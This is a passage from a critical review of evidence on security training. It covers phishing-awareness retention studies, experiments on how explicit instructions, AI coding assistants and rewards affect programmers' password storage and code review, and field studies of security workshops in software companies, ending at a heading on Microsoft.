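Other studies found that people kept more of what they had learned. Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education*, gave university students an online course that took 108 minutes on average, with exercises they had to pass before moving on. The students correctly judged 63% of emails before the course, 90% immediately after it and 85% five months later. However, they saw the same screenshots all three times, and the study had no untrained group to show how much of the improvement came from practice. In a study by Canova and others, a 30-minute game raised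 the detection rate from 57% to 91%, and the rate was still 82% after five months.

People in these three studies still did significantly better than before training at four months in the German office and at five months in the other two. Ho and colleagues, however, cite the same studies as evidence that people fall back to their old level after four to five months.

Even a very short lesson can have some lasting effect. In *Taking 5 minutes protects you for 5 months*, Berens, Mossano and Volkamer (2023) randomly assigned people to watch or not watch a five-minute video on how to check the web address behind a link, and to use one of two email displays. One display showed the address only at the bottom of the window. The other also showed it next to the link when the mouse pointer was over it.

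When the address appeared next to the link, people who had watched the video caught 89% of phishing emails at first and 82% five months later, while those who had not watched it caught about 63%. When the address was at the bottom, the viewers' rate fell from 81% to 60% over the same period. Non-viewers caught only 46% at five months, but the researchers compared the viewers' 60% with the non-viewers' initial 50% and found no significant difference, so the paper's title is true only of the display with the address next to the link.

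Even that result is shaky, because only 79 of the 193 original participants were in the final analysis, and the most successful group had 15 people, 14 of them men. Men did better than women on the first test, which may explain some of the group's success. After five months, the viewers in this group still caught at least 90% of most kinds of fake address, but only 57% of those with a subtle misspelling, such as "arnazon" for "amazon".

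Zhang reached the most pessimistic conclusion, from a pilot study of general security training in which people lost what they had learned within a month, and technical knowledge faded faster than practical knowledge about using computers. The German studies trained people in a specific skill and then tested that skill, which may be why the gains lasted longer. Luo, in *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me*, says earlier research found that employees typically forget phishing training after one to six months. A more precise figure is hard to give because the studies differ so much in what they taught and how they tested it.

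### What refreshers restore

Six months after the tutorial, Reinheimer and colleagues gave four groups of employees different reminders. One group read a text, one watched a video, one explored interactive examples of phishing emails, and one read a shortened text. The first three reminders typically took seven to ten minutes, and the shortened text took about three.

Employees who had just watched the video or explored the examples scored between 1.7 and 1.8, compared with 1.45 for those who had received no reminder. These reminders restored roughly half of what employees had forgotten since the tutorial. The longer text brought the score to 1.61 and the short text to 1.56. The three longer reminders did not differ significantly, so the study does not show which works best.

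The researchers report that the benefit of the video and the examples lasted at least another six months. A year after the tutorial, the video group scored 1.77 and the examples group 1.96, both significantly better than employees before the tutorial. But that comparison combines the effects of the tutorial and the reminder. The effect of the reminder alone is the difference between these groups and employees who attended the tutorial but received no reminder, who scored 1.55 after a year. Only 17 people remained in the video group and 12 in the examples group by then, so differences of this size could be chance.

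A short refresher every six months seems reasonable, mainly because it costs so little. The content may need to change each time. *Psychological manipulation*, a summary of research by CREST, a British security research centre, warns that one round of training is not enough but that repeating the same message does not work either. Zhang suggests alternating the topics, and also argues that people forget more slowly after each repetition, so an employer might eventually be able to stop the refreshers.

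### Forgetting at work

In all the German studies, people knew they were taking a test and had no other task to do at the same time. Reinheimer and colleagues call this a best case, since an employee who cannot recognise a phishing email in a quiz is unlikely to recognise one on a busy morning. The studies measure how long people keep the skill, without testing how long they go on using it at work.

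There is much less evidence about actual clicks. In San Diego, staff who had just finished their yearly course clicked about as often as those who had finished it long before, which suggests that the course had little benefit in the first place. Ho and colleagues also describe *Cyber Place Management and Crime Prevention* (2021), in which Back and Guerette sent a phishing email to about 2,000 employees of a US research university. Employees who had completed awareness training were more likely to click than those who had not.

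Back and Guerette warned that they had not truly randomised who received the training, and that up to six months may have passed between the training and the email. The delay could explain why training didn't help, but it cannot easily explain why trained people did worse, because forgetting a lesson should only return people to where they started. Differences between the two groups are a more likely reason. The training may also have given people false confidence, as it may have in the Zurich trial.

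Comparisons without randomisation can just as easily overstate the benefit of training. Kweon and others studied 7,089 organisations in Korea and found that those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. But an organisation that invests heavily in training probably also invests in better software and more security staff.

People's memory of a lesson and its effect on their behaviour may fade at different rates. Nwachukwu and colleagues describe an experiment by Dincelli and Chengalur-Smith that compared a security game using pictures with one using only text. The picture game was easier to learn from and helped people recall what they had learned, but the text game had the longer-lasting effect on behaviour. An employer who judged the games by a quiz might therefore have chosen the one with the shorter-lasting effect on behaviour.

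### Why people know more but do the same

The Leiden researchers argue on their blog that the difference between their knowledge and behaviour results is too large for established theories to explain. Their example is the Theory of Planned Behaviour, in which attitudes and other beliefs shape people's intentions, and intentions shape what they do. The theory already predicts that behaviour will change less than intentions, because people often fail to do what they intend.

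The usual gap between intentions and behaviour may be large enough to explain why security training changes behaviour less than it changes knowledge and attitudes. In the 47 experiments that Conner and Norman describe, behaviour changed about 55% as much as intentions. If security training followed the same pattern, a change of 1.02 in knowledge and attitudes would lead to a change of about 0.56 in behaviour, which is well inside the Leiden interval. In the experiments on exercise, behaviour changed only a third as much as intentions. That ratio would give a change of about 0.34, almost exactly what the Leiden team found. The match is partly luck, because knowing about a risk is not the same as intending to act on it.

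Effort seems to be one reason people do not do what they intend. Nwachukwu and colleagues cite an experiment by Jenkins and others that measured both intentions and behaviour. When a security policy took more effort to follow, people's intentions had less influence on what they did.

The Leiden team speculates that employers teach every security habit in much the same way, although choosing a password and spotting a fake email require different skills. Bullee and Junger's finding that narrow interventions work better fits this idea, but the Leiden team has not tested the idea directly.

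Bada, Sasse and Nurse place more blame on campaigns whose advice seems irrelevant, confusing or not worth the effort. Several studies reviewed by Nwachukwu and colleagues support parts of this argument. Training had more influence when it used people's own experiences and documents. Frightening messages produced more fear and stronger motivation in people at work than in people thinking about their personal computers, but those at work were also less confident that they could follow the advice and expected it to take more effort. Much of this evidence is about intentions, so it is more useful for understanding why people are unpersuaded than why persuaded people do nothing.

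Cormac Herley, in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), argues that people who ignore security advice may be making a sensible choice. Following the advice takes time every day, while the attack it prevents is rare and may mostly harm someone else. Suppose an employee receives 40 emails a day and spends 10 seconds checking each one. Over 220 working days, the checking takes about 24 hours, or three full days of work. If the employee would otherwise fall for one phishing email every ten years, and the company would bear the loss, the employee has little reason to check.

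The phishing trials offer some support for this argument. Most people closed the lesson within seconds, and those who had failed a test became more careful when a second failure would mean compulsory training. But lack of effort cannot be the whole explanation, because the German employees still missed one fake email in five when they were trying to follow the advice. They were tested immediately after a tutorial of several hours and had nothing to do except look for phishing.

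Herley's reasoning also applies to developers, since most of the benefit of their extra work goes to users they will never meet. If that is the main obstacle, asking developers for a secure product, or paying them for one, should achieve more than teaching them about attacks.

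## Experiments with programmers: knowledge, explicit instruction and rewards

Programmers often leave security out of their work because nobody has asked for it. The clearest evidence comes from a series of experiments, begun at the University of Bonn, in which researchers gave programmers the same task but asked only some of them to do it securely. The request had a much larger effect on the code than training had on clicks in the phishing trials, but many programmers who followed it still used weak methods.

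### Asking for secure passwords

A website should never store a password as the user typed it. It should combine the password with a random string, called a salt, and run the result through a hash function, a calculation that is impractical to reverse. The calculation should also be slow, usually because it repeats many times, so that a thief who steals the database cannot quickly test millions of guesses.

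In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration page for a social network. They expanded the group to 40 in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018). They told half of the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half only that the study was about how easy some programming tools were to use.

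Two of the 20 uninstructed students tried to protect the passwords, compared with 14 of the 20 instructed ones. Those two gave up, so no uninstructed student handed in a secure solution, while 12 instructed students did. A solution counted as secure if it used any hash function. The odds ratio for trying was 19, with a 95% interval from 3 to 220. The interval is wide because the study was small, but even an odds ratio of 3 would be a large effect.

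Eight of the uninstructed students said they had not known that hashing and salting were important. Others said that getting the page to work came first, or that security was not part of the task. Ignorance was probably not the main problem, though. The researchers had assigned students at random to groups balanced by skill, so the instructed group probably contained about as many students who knew nothing about hashing. Most of that group succeeded anyway, because the method was easy to look up. Every student with a secure solution had copied code from the internet.

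Knowing about security was not enough without the instruction. Among the first 20 students, Naiakshina and colleagues found some who understood secure storage well but did not apply it, and others who knew very little but wrote secure code. In the full group of 40, students who had taken security courses were not significantly more likely to protect the passwords (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.29 to 7.02), but the study was too small to rule out a large benefit from the courses.

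The researchers also had half of each group use Spring, a programming framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords. The rest had to write the protection themselves or find a library. Everyone who tried to protect the passwords with Spring scored 6 out of 7 for security, while those without it averaged 4.3. But Spring protected passwords only if programmers chose to use the function, and none of the uninstructed students handed in a solution that used it. The researchers looked for a framework that would protect passwords by default and found none.

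Students were also poor judges of what they would have done without the instruction. Of the 14 instructed students who believed they had stored the passwords securely, nine said they would have done so unprompted. Most of them were probably wrong, since only 2 of the 20 uninstructed students tried to store them securely. A company that asks its developers whether they would think of safety unprompted is likely to get similarly optimistic answers.

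### Freelancers and company developers

Many students said they would have protected the passwords if they had been working for a real company. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. The main comparison excludes one freelancer who suspected that the job was a study.

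Of the 21 freelancers whose task mentioned security, 13 (62%) used a hash function in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 (19%) whose task did not. None of the 20 students who were not told about security had used one. The difference between 4 of 21 and 0 of 20 could easily be chance, though working for what seemed to be a real client may have helped the freelancers a little.

Asking was less effective at producing good security. Only 5 of the 21 instructed freelancers reached 6 points, which corresponds to the industry standard, compared with 2 of the 21 uninstructed ones. Five of the 13 instructed freelancers who hashed the passwords used MD5, an outdated function that attackers can break quickly, and added no salt. Several other freelancers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. One told the researchers it was "very tough to decrypt". These freelancers tried to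 do what the client wanted but did not know how.

The researchers offered some freelancers €100 for the job and others €200, although they eventually paid everyone €200. Six of the 20 who accepted the lower offer submitted a secure first version, compared with 11 of the 22 who accepted the higher one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to establish whether higher pay improves security. The higher fee was also for the whole job, so freelancers would have earned it with or without secure passwords.

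Freelancers seemed to see security as extra work. When offered €100, 11 of 31 accepted the task if it mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 if it did not. One freelancer who had stored passwords without protection asked for another €20 to add it. The refusals slightly weaken the main comparison, because those who accepted a task that mentioned security may have been more confident that they could do it.

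The Bonn team later repeated the experiment with developers employed by German companies, who did better than both students and freelancers. But the instruction again had a significant effect, as Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*.

### Asking reviewers to look for flaws

In many companies, a second programmer reads new code before it goes into the product. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether an instruction would help these reviewers too. They gave 150 participants, most of them professional software engineers, 160 lines of code with two vulnerabilities: it wrote users' email addresses and unprotected passwords to an error log, and it hashed passwords with MD5.

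The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One group received no instructions about security. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of those groups also had a checklist.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the passwords in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
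| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction tripled the probability that a reviewer would find at least one of the two flaws, from 24% (8 of 33 reviewers) to 72% (84 of 117). Braz and colleagues say that it made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but about eight is the ratio of the odds, which were 0.32 (8/25) without the instruction and 2.55 (84/33) with it.

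Tripling the detection rate with one instruction is still a large improvement. However, reviewers who concentrate on security may pay less attention to other faults. The experiment could not measure this because the researchers had removed other problems from the code to avoid confusing the results. The participants were unusually persistent, since more than two thirds of the people who opened the experiment did not finish it.

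The checklists had no significant effect, although both contained items that pointed to the two flaws and the shorter one left out everything irrelevant to the code. The groups were small, so a modest benefit is still possible. For the passwords in the log, the 95% interval for the difference between the short checklist and the instruction alone runs from about 22 percentage points worse to 22 points better.

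The reviewers' explanations suggest why a checklist might not help. Some ignored it or read it only after finishing the review. Others read it but still missed the use of MD5 because they did not know that this hash function was weak. One reviewer had considered MD5 a good choice. A checklist can remind reviewers to look at the hash function, but they must already know which functions are weak unless the checklist names them.

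Instructed reviewers seem to have missed the two flaws for different reasons. Those who missed the passwords in the log mostly said they had overlooked the problem, while those who missed MD5 mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience. Training would probably have helped more with MD5 than with the log, although the researchers did not train anyone.

### Security experience and secure code

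If knowledge limits how well programmers follow an instruction, those with a security background should write safer code. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern among 159 developers, most of them freelancers. Each developer built part of a small website where users could register, log in and save links. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working solutions for five common weaknesses and gave a point for each one avoided.

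Developers who reported security experience averaged 1.95 points out of 5, and those who reported none averaged 2.20. After adjusting for other differences, including programming experience and whether the developer had used an AI assistant, the researchers found an odds ratio of 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.10. The interval includes 1, so there is no good evidence that security experience made the code worse. Any benefit is probably small, because even at the upper end of the interval, security experience would raise the average share of weaknesses avoided only from about 41% to about 43%.

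Programming experience did predict safer code. The odds ratio for every additional five years or so was 1.23 (interval 1.05 to 1.45), which corresponds to a rise from about 41% to about 46% of weaknesses avoided. These odds ratios come from the paper's results table, and the slightly different ones in its text lead to the same conclusions.

Security courses could still be useful despite this result. The researchers did not assign anyone to take a course, and relied on developers to describe their own backgrounds. Of the 138 developers, 82 reported "security experience", which could mean a single course, a degree, a job at a security company or a spare-time project. If a short course many years ago counted as much as a career in security, the comparison could easily hide a benefit from serious training.

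Because the study reminded everyone about security, it also could not show whether a course would make programmers think about it without a reminder. In the Bonn experiments, uninstructed programmers rarely thought about security, and a good course might change that.

The results suggest that a general instruction has limited value. Among the 47 developers who worked without AI, only 21% left the site open to attackers who type database commands into a form, and 40% stored passwords insecurely. But 96% left it open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. The developers may not have known about this attack, or may have thought preventing it was not worth the effort in a task of about two hours. Either way, telling them to "pay attention to security" was not enough, and naming the attack might have worked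 better.

### When an AI assistant writes the code

An AI assistant could make instructions less important by adding security measures that developers didn't request. In the study by Jost and colleagues, developers averaged 1.81 points without AI, 2.07 with the free version of Google's Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version. None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The clearest gap was in password storage, which was insecure in 40% of the solutions written without AI and just under 19% of those written with it.

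Yardim and colleagues repeated the Bonn password task with AI assistants available. They randomly assigned each participant to receive no special instruction, an instruction to use AI, an instruction to store passwords securely, or both instructions. They ran the experiment first with 21 students in a laboratory in 2023 and then with 80 freelancers working remotely in 2024.

Only 8 of the 21 students got the registration page to work, so their results are weak evidence of how often assistants improve security. The screen recordings are more useful because they show how students treated an assistant's advice. One student, who had no instruction about security, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. The answer included several suggestions for making the page work and a recommendation to use bcrypt, a strong hash function. The student used every suggestion except bcrypt, then told the interviewer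 that security had not come to mind.

Two students whose instructions did mention security also rejected bcrypt, because it required an additional software library. One had trouble installing the library and the other preferred to do without it. ChatGPT could produce the better method, but each student asked for something simpler and received a weaker one, in one case with no salt.

The freelancers' results provide clearer evidence about instructions. The table below shows how many of the 20 people in each group used a hash function in their first submission, and the group's average security score out of 7.

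| Instruction to freelancers | Used a hash function | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 20 | 1.3 |
| Use AI | 2 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Store passwords securely | 16 of 20 | 4.0 |
| Both | 14 of 20 | 3.3 |

Explicit instruction still made a large difference. Of the 40 freelancers given the security instruction, 30 used a hash function, compared with 6 of the 40 without it. Telling freelancers to use AI did not make up for leaving security out of the task.

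In the group with both instructions, all 13 people who used an assistant hashed the passwords, compared with 1 of the 7 who did not use one. Yardim and colleagues take this as evidence that AI improves security when developers have the right instructions. It may, but participants chose whether to follow the instruction to use AI, and those who ignored it may have been careless readers who also ignored the one about passwords. Four of the 13 assistant users chose weak hashing methods, one of them MD5.

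Adding these freelancers to the two earlier experiments gives a consistent picture.

| Experiment | Secure without the instruction | Secure with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Students, no AI assistants | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers, no AI assistants | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers, AI assistants available | 6 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

AI assistants have improved greatly since 2024. A current one might hash the passwords by default, so a developer who accepts whatever it writes would get the secure version. The developer's instructions would then matter less for well-known problems like this one. The experiment cannot show how often this happens now, but it does show that developers can have good advice on the screen and leave it out of the product.

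### Rewarding secure code

A programmer who knows about a flaw may still put other work ahead of fixing it. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward would help, using 84 students in a software engineering course at the University of Klagenfurt. The students formed 14 teams, and each team spent a semester building a multiplayer game for Android phones.

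All the teams received reports from automatic scanners that listed possible security problems in their code. Students in eight teams could earn up to 20 bonus points, enough to raise their final mark by a full grade, for improving their security scan results. Students in the other six teams could earn the same number of points for improving general code quality, so they had the same kind of information about their security problems but no bonus for fixing them.

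The teams with the security bonus had a median of 5 issues per 100 lines of code, compared with 8 for the other teams. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.034). If the bonus had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. Rass and colleagues conclude that incentives measurably improve security.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers assigned the two bonuses by course section, and there were only four sections. Two of the three instructors in the security sections taught no section in the other group, so differences in teaching could have affected the results. The teams with the security bonus were also larger, averaging 6.5 students compared with 5.3.

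A more serious problem is that the teams with the security bonus already had fewer issues per line at the end of the first of the course's three stages, when nobody could yet earn a bonus. Knowing that a bonus was coming may have made them careful from the start, although they gained little by starting with clean code because the bonus rewarded improvement from one stage to the next. The early gap may simply mean that these teams were better or had a different instructor.

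The difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.28) when the researchers controlled for the stage and whether the code ran on the phone or the server. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much their code improved between stages, which is what the bonus rewarded. Rewarding security may well work, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does. Another team varied incentives in an experiment with AI engineers, who were building predictive models.

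The study also illustrates a risk of rewarding a measurement. Some of the scanner findings concerned general code quality, and scanners miss some real vulnerabilities and flag harmless code. A team could have earned points by fixing the easiest warnings first and leaving a dangerous flaw alone. The researchers saw no obvious cheating, but they did not attack the finished games to see which were harder to break into.

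### Lacking knowledge and lacking a reason

Insecure code looks the same whether the programmer did not know how to secure it or had no reason to try. The study of freelancers by Yardim and colleagues helps to tell the two apart, because when someone submitted code that left passwords unprotected, the researchers asked for a secure version.

Of the 40 freelancers whose original task did not mention security, 32 received this request. Afterwards, 28 of them had a solution that used a hash function, though nobody had given them a lesson in the meantime. The obstacle for these 28 was that they had not been asked, since they either knew how to protect passwords or could find out during the job. A course on password storage would have taught many of them something they could already do.

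Lack of knowledge still limited the quality of the work. Sixteen of the 28 reached the industry standard and 12 used something weaker. The other four programmers relied on Base64, and two of them declined to revise their work, confident that the passwords were already encrypted. Asking these four again would probably not have helped. They needed someone to explain the mistake, or a tool that made the right choice for them.

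A course could therefore be worthwhile even if most developers respond well to instructions. But it would help most with mistakes that people make while trying to be secure, such as trusting MD5, and less when nobody has asked for security. In that case, the person to train may be the one who writes the task, because they have to know that passwords need protection before they can ask for it. In many companies that person is a product manager, who may never write any code.

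The size of the effect in these experiments partly reflects how closely the instruction matched the measurement. The researchers asked for secure passwords and then checked the passwords. Such an instruction doesn't help with risks that a manager forgets to mention. When Jost and colleagues asked for security in general, most of the websites built for them had several weaknesses.

Developers might also stop noticing an instruction about security if it came with every task. Each programmer in these experiments received it once or twice, in a job that usually took between a few hours and a few days. Workshops inside companies are meant to build longer-lasting habits, and they involve products with real users and deadlines.

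Most of the programmers in these studies were students and freelancers. Company developers did better in the Bonn series, perhaps because they had more experience or their employers expected more of them. They may need the instruction less often, although it still improved their work.

The tasks also had known solutions, which many AI safety problems lack. A student who searches for secure password storage can find working code within minutes and paste it in. An instruction might lead an AI developer to run more tests or ask for more time, but these experiments give no reason to expect that an instruction alone would produce a safe model.

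## Training inside software companies: field studies and vulnerability records

Software teams that receive security training usually fix the flaws the trainer points out. Fewer change how they work afterward, and those that do tend to have a manager who makes time for security work or a tool that automates it. These findings come from researchers who spent months with a few development teams or interviewed them before and after training. None of the researchers assigned teams to training at random or measured whether the teams' later code had fewer vulnerabilities. Their studies are therefore more useful for explaining why training succeeds or fails than for estimating how often it succeeds.

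### Fixing the flaws without changing the routine

One way to get developers' attention is a penetration test, in which security experts attack software with its owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016), in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, followed a team at a major software vendor for a year, starting at the time of such a test. The team's 37 members, in Asia, Europe and North America, made a web dashboard for business data. Outside consultants spent two months attacking the product and reported 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of them critical. A month later, a consultant ran a three-day workshop for 23 members of the team, with a talk, hacking exercises and a group contest.

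The developers enjoyed the workshop, and some called it an eye-opener. They had dealt with only 4% of the flaws before the workshop, but they fixed about 77% in the two months after it and eventually resolved almost all of them. Türpe and colleagues could not tell whether the workshop or the release schedule led to the fixes.

Six to ten months after the workshop, the researchers interviewed 14 members of the team, who said they were more aware of security but could not name a specific change in how they worked. The researchers also searched the team's internal wiki and meeting minutes, where they found plans for the repairs and little else about security. One of the seven subteams had added a few general reminders to its checklist, such as to consider whether a new feature might introduce vulnerabilities.

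Poller, Kocksch and colleagues explain in *Can security become a routine?* (2017) that this happened because developers handled the vulnerabilities in a "stabilization routine", separate from the work of building features. The interviews by Türpe and colleagues show how such a separation works. The consultants entered each flaw in the same tracking system as other defects, so developers could fix it and close the entry. Managers watched the number of open entries and wanted it to fall, and the job ended once it had.

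New features went through a different process, in which managers ranked proposals by expected business value. Security never appeared on the list because managers thought customers could not see it. One developer said of extra security work that "if we did not do it, nobody would notice". Unlike fixing an existing flaw, preventing a future one had no entry in the tracking system and no manager pushing for it.

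Managers believed training was enough and that the teams would look after security themselves, while developers wanted managers to make security a requirement. Poller and colleagues found that the group they studied recognised the need for change but defended the structure that prevented it, and the training did not help them resolve this contradiction. According to Türpe and colleagues, the consultant was good at demonstrating attacks but rarely discussed how to fix the flaws or who should be responsible for security afterwards.

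These two papers may describe the same fieldwork, so they should not count as two independent failures. The paper by Türpe and colleagues revises a 2016 poster by Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, *First-time security audits as a turning point?*, whose authors all worked on the 2017 paper too. However, *Light-touch Interventions to Improve Software Development Security*, by Weir, Blair and colleagues, says the group in the 2017 paper had about 15 people, so that group may have been part of the larger team or a different one.

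### Workshops that prepare developers to talk to product managers

A product manager usually decides how developers spend their time, and has to weigh every security improvement against the features that customers want. In *Incorporating software security*, Weir, Becker and Blair (2022) describe workshops that help developers make the case for security to that manager.

The workshops take about five hours in total, and someone from the company runs them after one or two hours of preparation. They begin with a game in which small groups act as product managers of an imaginary project, choose among security improvements with different costs, and then learn which attacks they have stopped. The groups can almost never stop every attack, so they have to decide which ones matter most to the business.

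The developers then answer the question "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" for their own product. They list the threats, vote with coloured dots on which are most likely and which would do the most harm, and choose the four or so that seem most important. They also roughly estimate what it would cost to deal with each one.

In the last workshop, participants work out how dealing with each threat would benefit the company. Weir and colleagues added this step because product managers find it hard to compare a possible disaster with a new feature. One web development firm created gold, silver and bronze security packages so that clients could choose and pay for a level of protection.

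In *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues tested an earlier version of the programme, without the last workshop, in three companies, with about six hours of sessions over three months. The facilitator, who was not a security expert, avoided giving developers orders because the researchers expected them to resist being told what to do but enjoy solving problems they considered important. The researchers interviewed team members before the workshops and about a month after they ended, then contacted the companies again after a year.

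| Company | Changes after the workshops | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm with about 50 staff | Automatic check for flaws in third-party components, review of user permissions, regular study of common vulnerabilities | Component check still in use, regular study abandoned |
| Tiny non-profit that trains students | Security checks on laptops, threat assessment for a new project | Threat assessment part of every student's induction, security on the code review form |
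| Large multinational | None that the researchers could credit to the workshops | No interview |

The changes that lasted were ones the teams had built into a tool or a standard procedure. The component check, for example, was part of the software firm's build process. The firm stopped studying common vulnerabilities because developers had no time to fix the problems they found. It also gave up a game in which one developer secretly planted flaws for reviewers to find, after colleagues accused someone of sabotage over an honest mistake.

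The evidence from Weir and colleagues does not prove, as they say it does, that the workshops can improve the security of code over the long term. They acknowledge later in the paper that they relied on the teams' own accounts and did not measure the security of the code. The two companies that gave an interview after a year were also the two that had reported changes. At the software firm, customers had begun to ask strict questions about security before buying, which might have kept the component check going without any workshop.

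The newer version of the workshops involved 88 developers in eight organisations, from a surveying company with 20 staff to a government department with 6,000. Weir and colleagues interviewed some of the participants before the workshops and again about three months later. They used these interviews to rate how far each team had adopted two activities: assessing threats and involving product managers in security decisions. The scale ran from 0, if nobody mentioned the activity, to 4, if the team did it in every new project.

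Product managers' involvement improved greatly in four of the eight groups and somewhat in two more. Only two groups were assessing threats in their projects before the workshops, compared with six afterwards.

These ratings depend on what people chose to talk about. To avoid influencing the answers, the interviewers did not ask directly about either activity, so a team could score 0 on one because nobody mentioned it. People who have spent hours discussing threats are more likely to mention them three months later, whether or not they have changed how they work. For one group, the improvement the researchers describe consists of sales pitches its members gave during the workshop. The study also had no comparison group of teams that had not taken part.

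Half of the groups included a product manager, but this made no noticeable difference. Involvement of product managers rose by an average of 2.0 levels in those groups and 2.3 in the others. Who led the workshops seemed to matter more. The average rise was 3.0 levels when the team's line manager led them and 0.5 when a developer did. Weir and colleagues suggest that managers may be better at running meetings or have more power to introduce changes. The second explanation fits the experience of Türpe's team. However, developers led only two groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

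The teams and research methods differed too much for a fair comparison to show that these workshops work and the consultants' workshop did not. The team that Türpe and colleagues studied was spread over three continents, and its managers thought customers did not care about security. Several of Weir's teams worked in small companies, some with customers who were asking for security. Türpe and colleagues searched the team's records for changes in its routines, while Weir and colleagues mostly relied on what people said about workshops that the researchers had designed themselves.

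### A security expert within the team

A trainer who leaves after three days cannot help a developer who runs into a problem months later. Such problems may also be hard to recognise. Lopez, Sharp and colleagues (2023) note in *Security Responses in Software Development* that developers typically make hundreds of decisions a day, very few of which have obvious consequences for security.

*An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) is a study of a team with its own security expert. One of the researchers, a doctoral student with a background in security, worked at the company as a software engineer three days a week for eight months. Two months before the student arrived, management told the team to adopt a secure development process. It then chose one of the team's engineers, who already knew a lot about security, to promote it.

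For the first three months, little changed. The expert and one colleague worked through compliance checklists on their own and gave the others brief updates at the morning meeting. Then the expert wrote an analysis of how someone might attack one of the team's products and asked everybody to comment on it. The team also began holding meetings in which each engineer scored the risk of a known flaw. Anyone whose score differed widely from the others had to explain why, which exposed misunderstandings about how the product worked.

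Over the eight months, the team recorded 15 security problems outside the compliance work, approved eight of them for repair and scheduled six. Engineers also began to think about security without being reminded. Several added checks on what users could type into forms, and one warned another team about a possible flaw in its application. The expert learned from the meetings too. After more than 18 months with the team, the expert still did not know the products well enough to propose fixes that always worked.

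The team continued to prioritize features. It set aside two of the scheduled repairs to handle urgent customer requests. In one planning meeting, after the team included a few security tasks, the lead engineer suggested adding "some real tickets."

Management's order had been in force for about five months before the change, so it does not explain the timing. The order may still have been necessary, since it gave the expert an official role and some time for the work. The student was also a second security specialist, who found flaws and helped write demonstration attacks, so this team had more help than a company would get by appointing one expert. Tuladhar and colleagues make a good case that engineers learned more from discussing their own product than from working through a general checklist, but they did not measure whether the product became harder to attack.

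### How much training developers receive

Most developers receive much less help than this. For *Training Developers to Code Securely*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024) surveyed 962 people in 59 countries who write code regularly. Only 39.6% said that anyone had offered them training relevant to software security or privacy at work. Some of those described training in something other than secure coding, such as avoiding phishing emails, and 220 people (22.9% of the total) described training in secure coding. Another 75 said they had received an offer but did not describe it. Even if all 75 meant secure-coding training, the figure would be 31%.

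The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, a conference talk and social media. People interested in security were probably more likely to respond, so the figure for all developers may be lower.

The quality of the training varied too. Of the 87 people whose answers showed how often they were trained, 35 described continuous training, while 31 had training once a year or had received it only once. One person's training consisted of reading and signing a document about the company's focus on security. Another missed the training because of pressure to finish a project.

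Ryan and colleagues also looked for studies that focused on whether secure-coding training leads to more secure code, and found none. Some researchers had examined the question as a side issue, including the organisers of Build It, Break It, Fix It, a contest in which teams wrote software and then attacked each other's work. They reported a fairly large effect for teams that had taken a related online course, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Other researchers later concluded from the contest that training probably has a small effect at most, and a literature review that cited them asked why education was "not working". The original result does not support either claim because, like the Leiden team's figure for behaviour, it is consistent with no effect or with a large one.

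### What vendors say about their own training

Companies that sell training publish more impressive figures. In *Trust Score Reveals the Value of Secure-by-Design Upskilling Initiatives*, Madou (2024) reports that customers of Secure Code Warrior, an online training platform, saw vulnerabilities fall by between 22% and 84% after training. Madou says companies with 7,000 or more developers can expect a fall of between 47% and 53%.

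The data cover 26% of Secure Code Warrior's customers. Madou does not explain how the company selected them, how they counted vulnerabilities or how long the declines took. The larger problem is that the data include no untrained companies or teams for comparison.

Suppose a company has 1,000 known vulnerabilities when it buys training and 500 a year later. During that year, it may also have bought a scanning tool, hired security staff and retired an old product. If a similar company made the same other changes without the training and went from 1,000 vulnerabilities to 550, the training prevented or removed only 50. That is about 9% of the 550 that would have remained without it, although the vendor could truthfully report a 50% drop.

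The customers in the data may also differ from the rest, since those that keep good records of their vulnerabilities and agree to share them probably take security most seriously. Some companies may buy training after an unusually bad year, when regression to the mean would bring an improvement anyway. The similar results among the largest companies do not remove these doubts, since large companies often buy similar tools and face similar audits. The figures could also understate the benefit of training, because developers who learn to recognise flaws may report old ones that nobody had noticed.

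A large employer could produce much better evidence at little extra cost. It cannot train thousands of developers on the same day, so some teams have to wait. If it chose at random which teams to train first, it could use the same scanner to compare new code from trained teams with new code from teams still waiting. It would need to assign whole teams rather than individual developers, because colleagues work on the same code and share what they learn. With several dozen teams, the employer could tell whether a reduction in vulnerabilities of around 50% was due to the training.

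### Microsoft stops work on Windows

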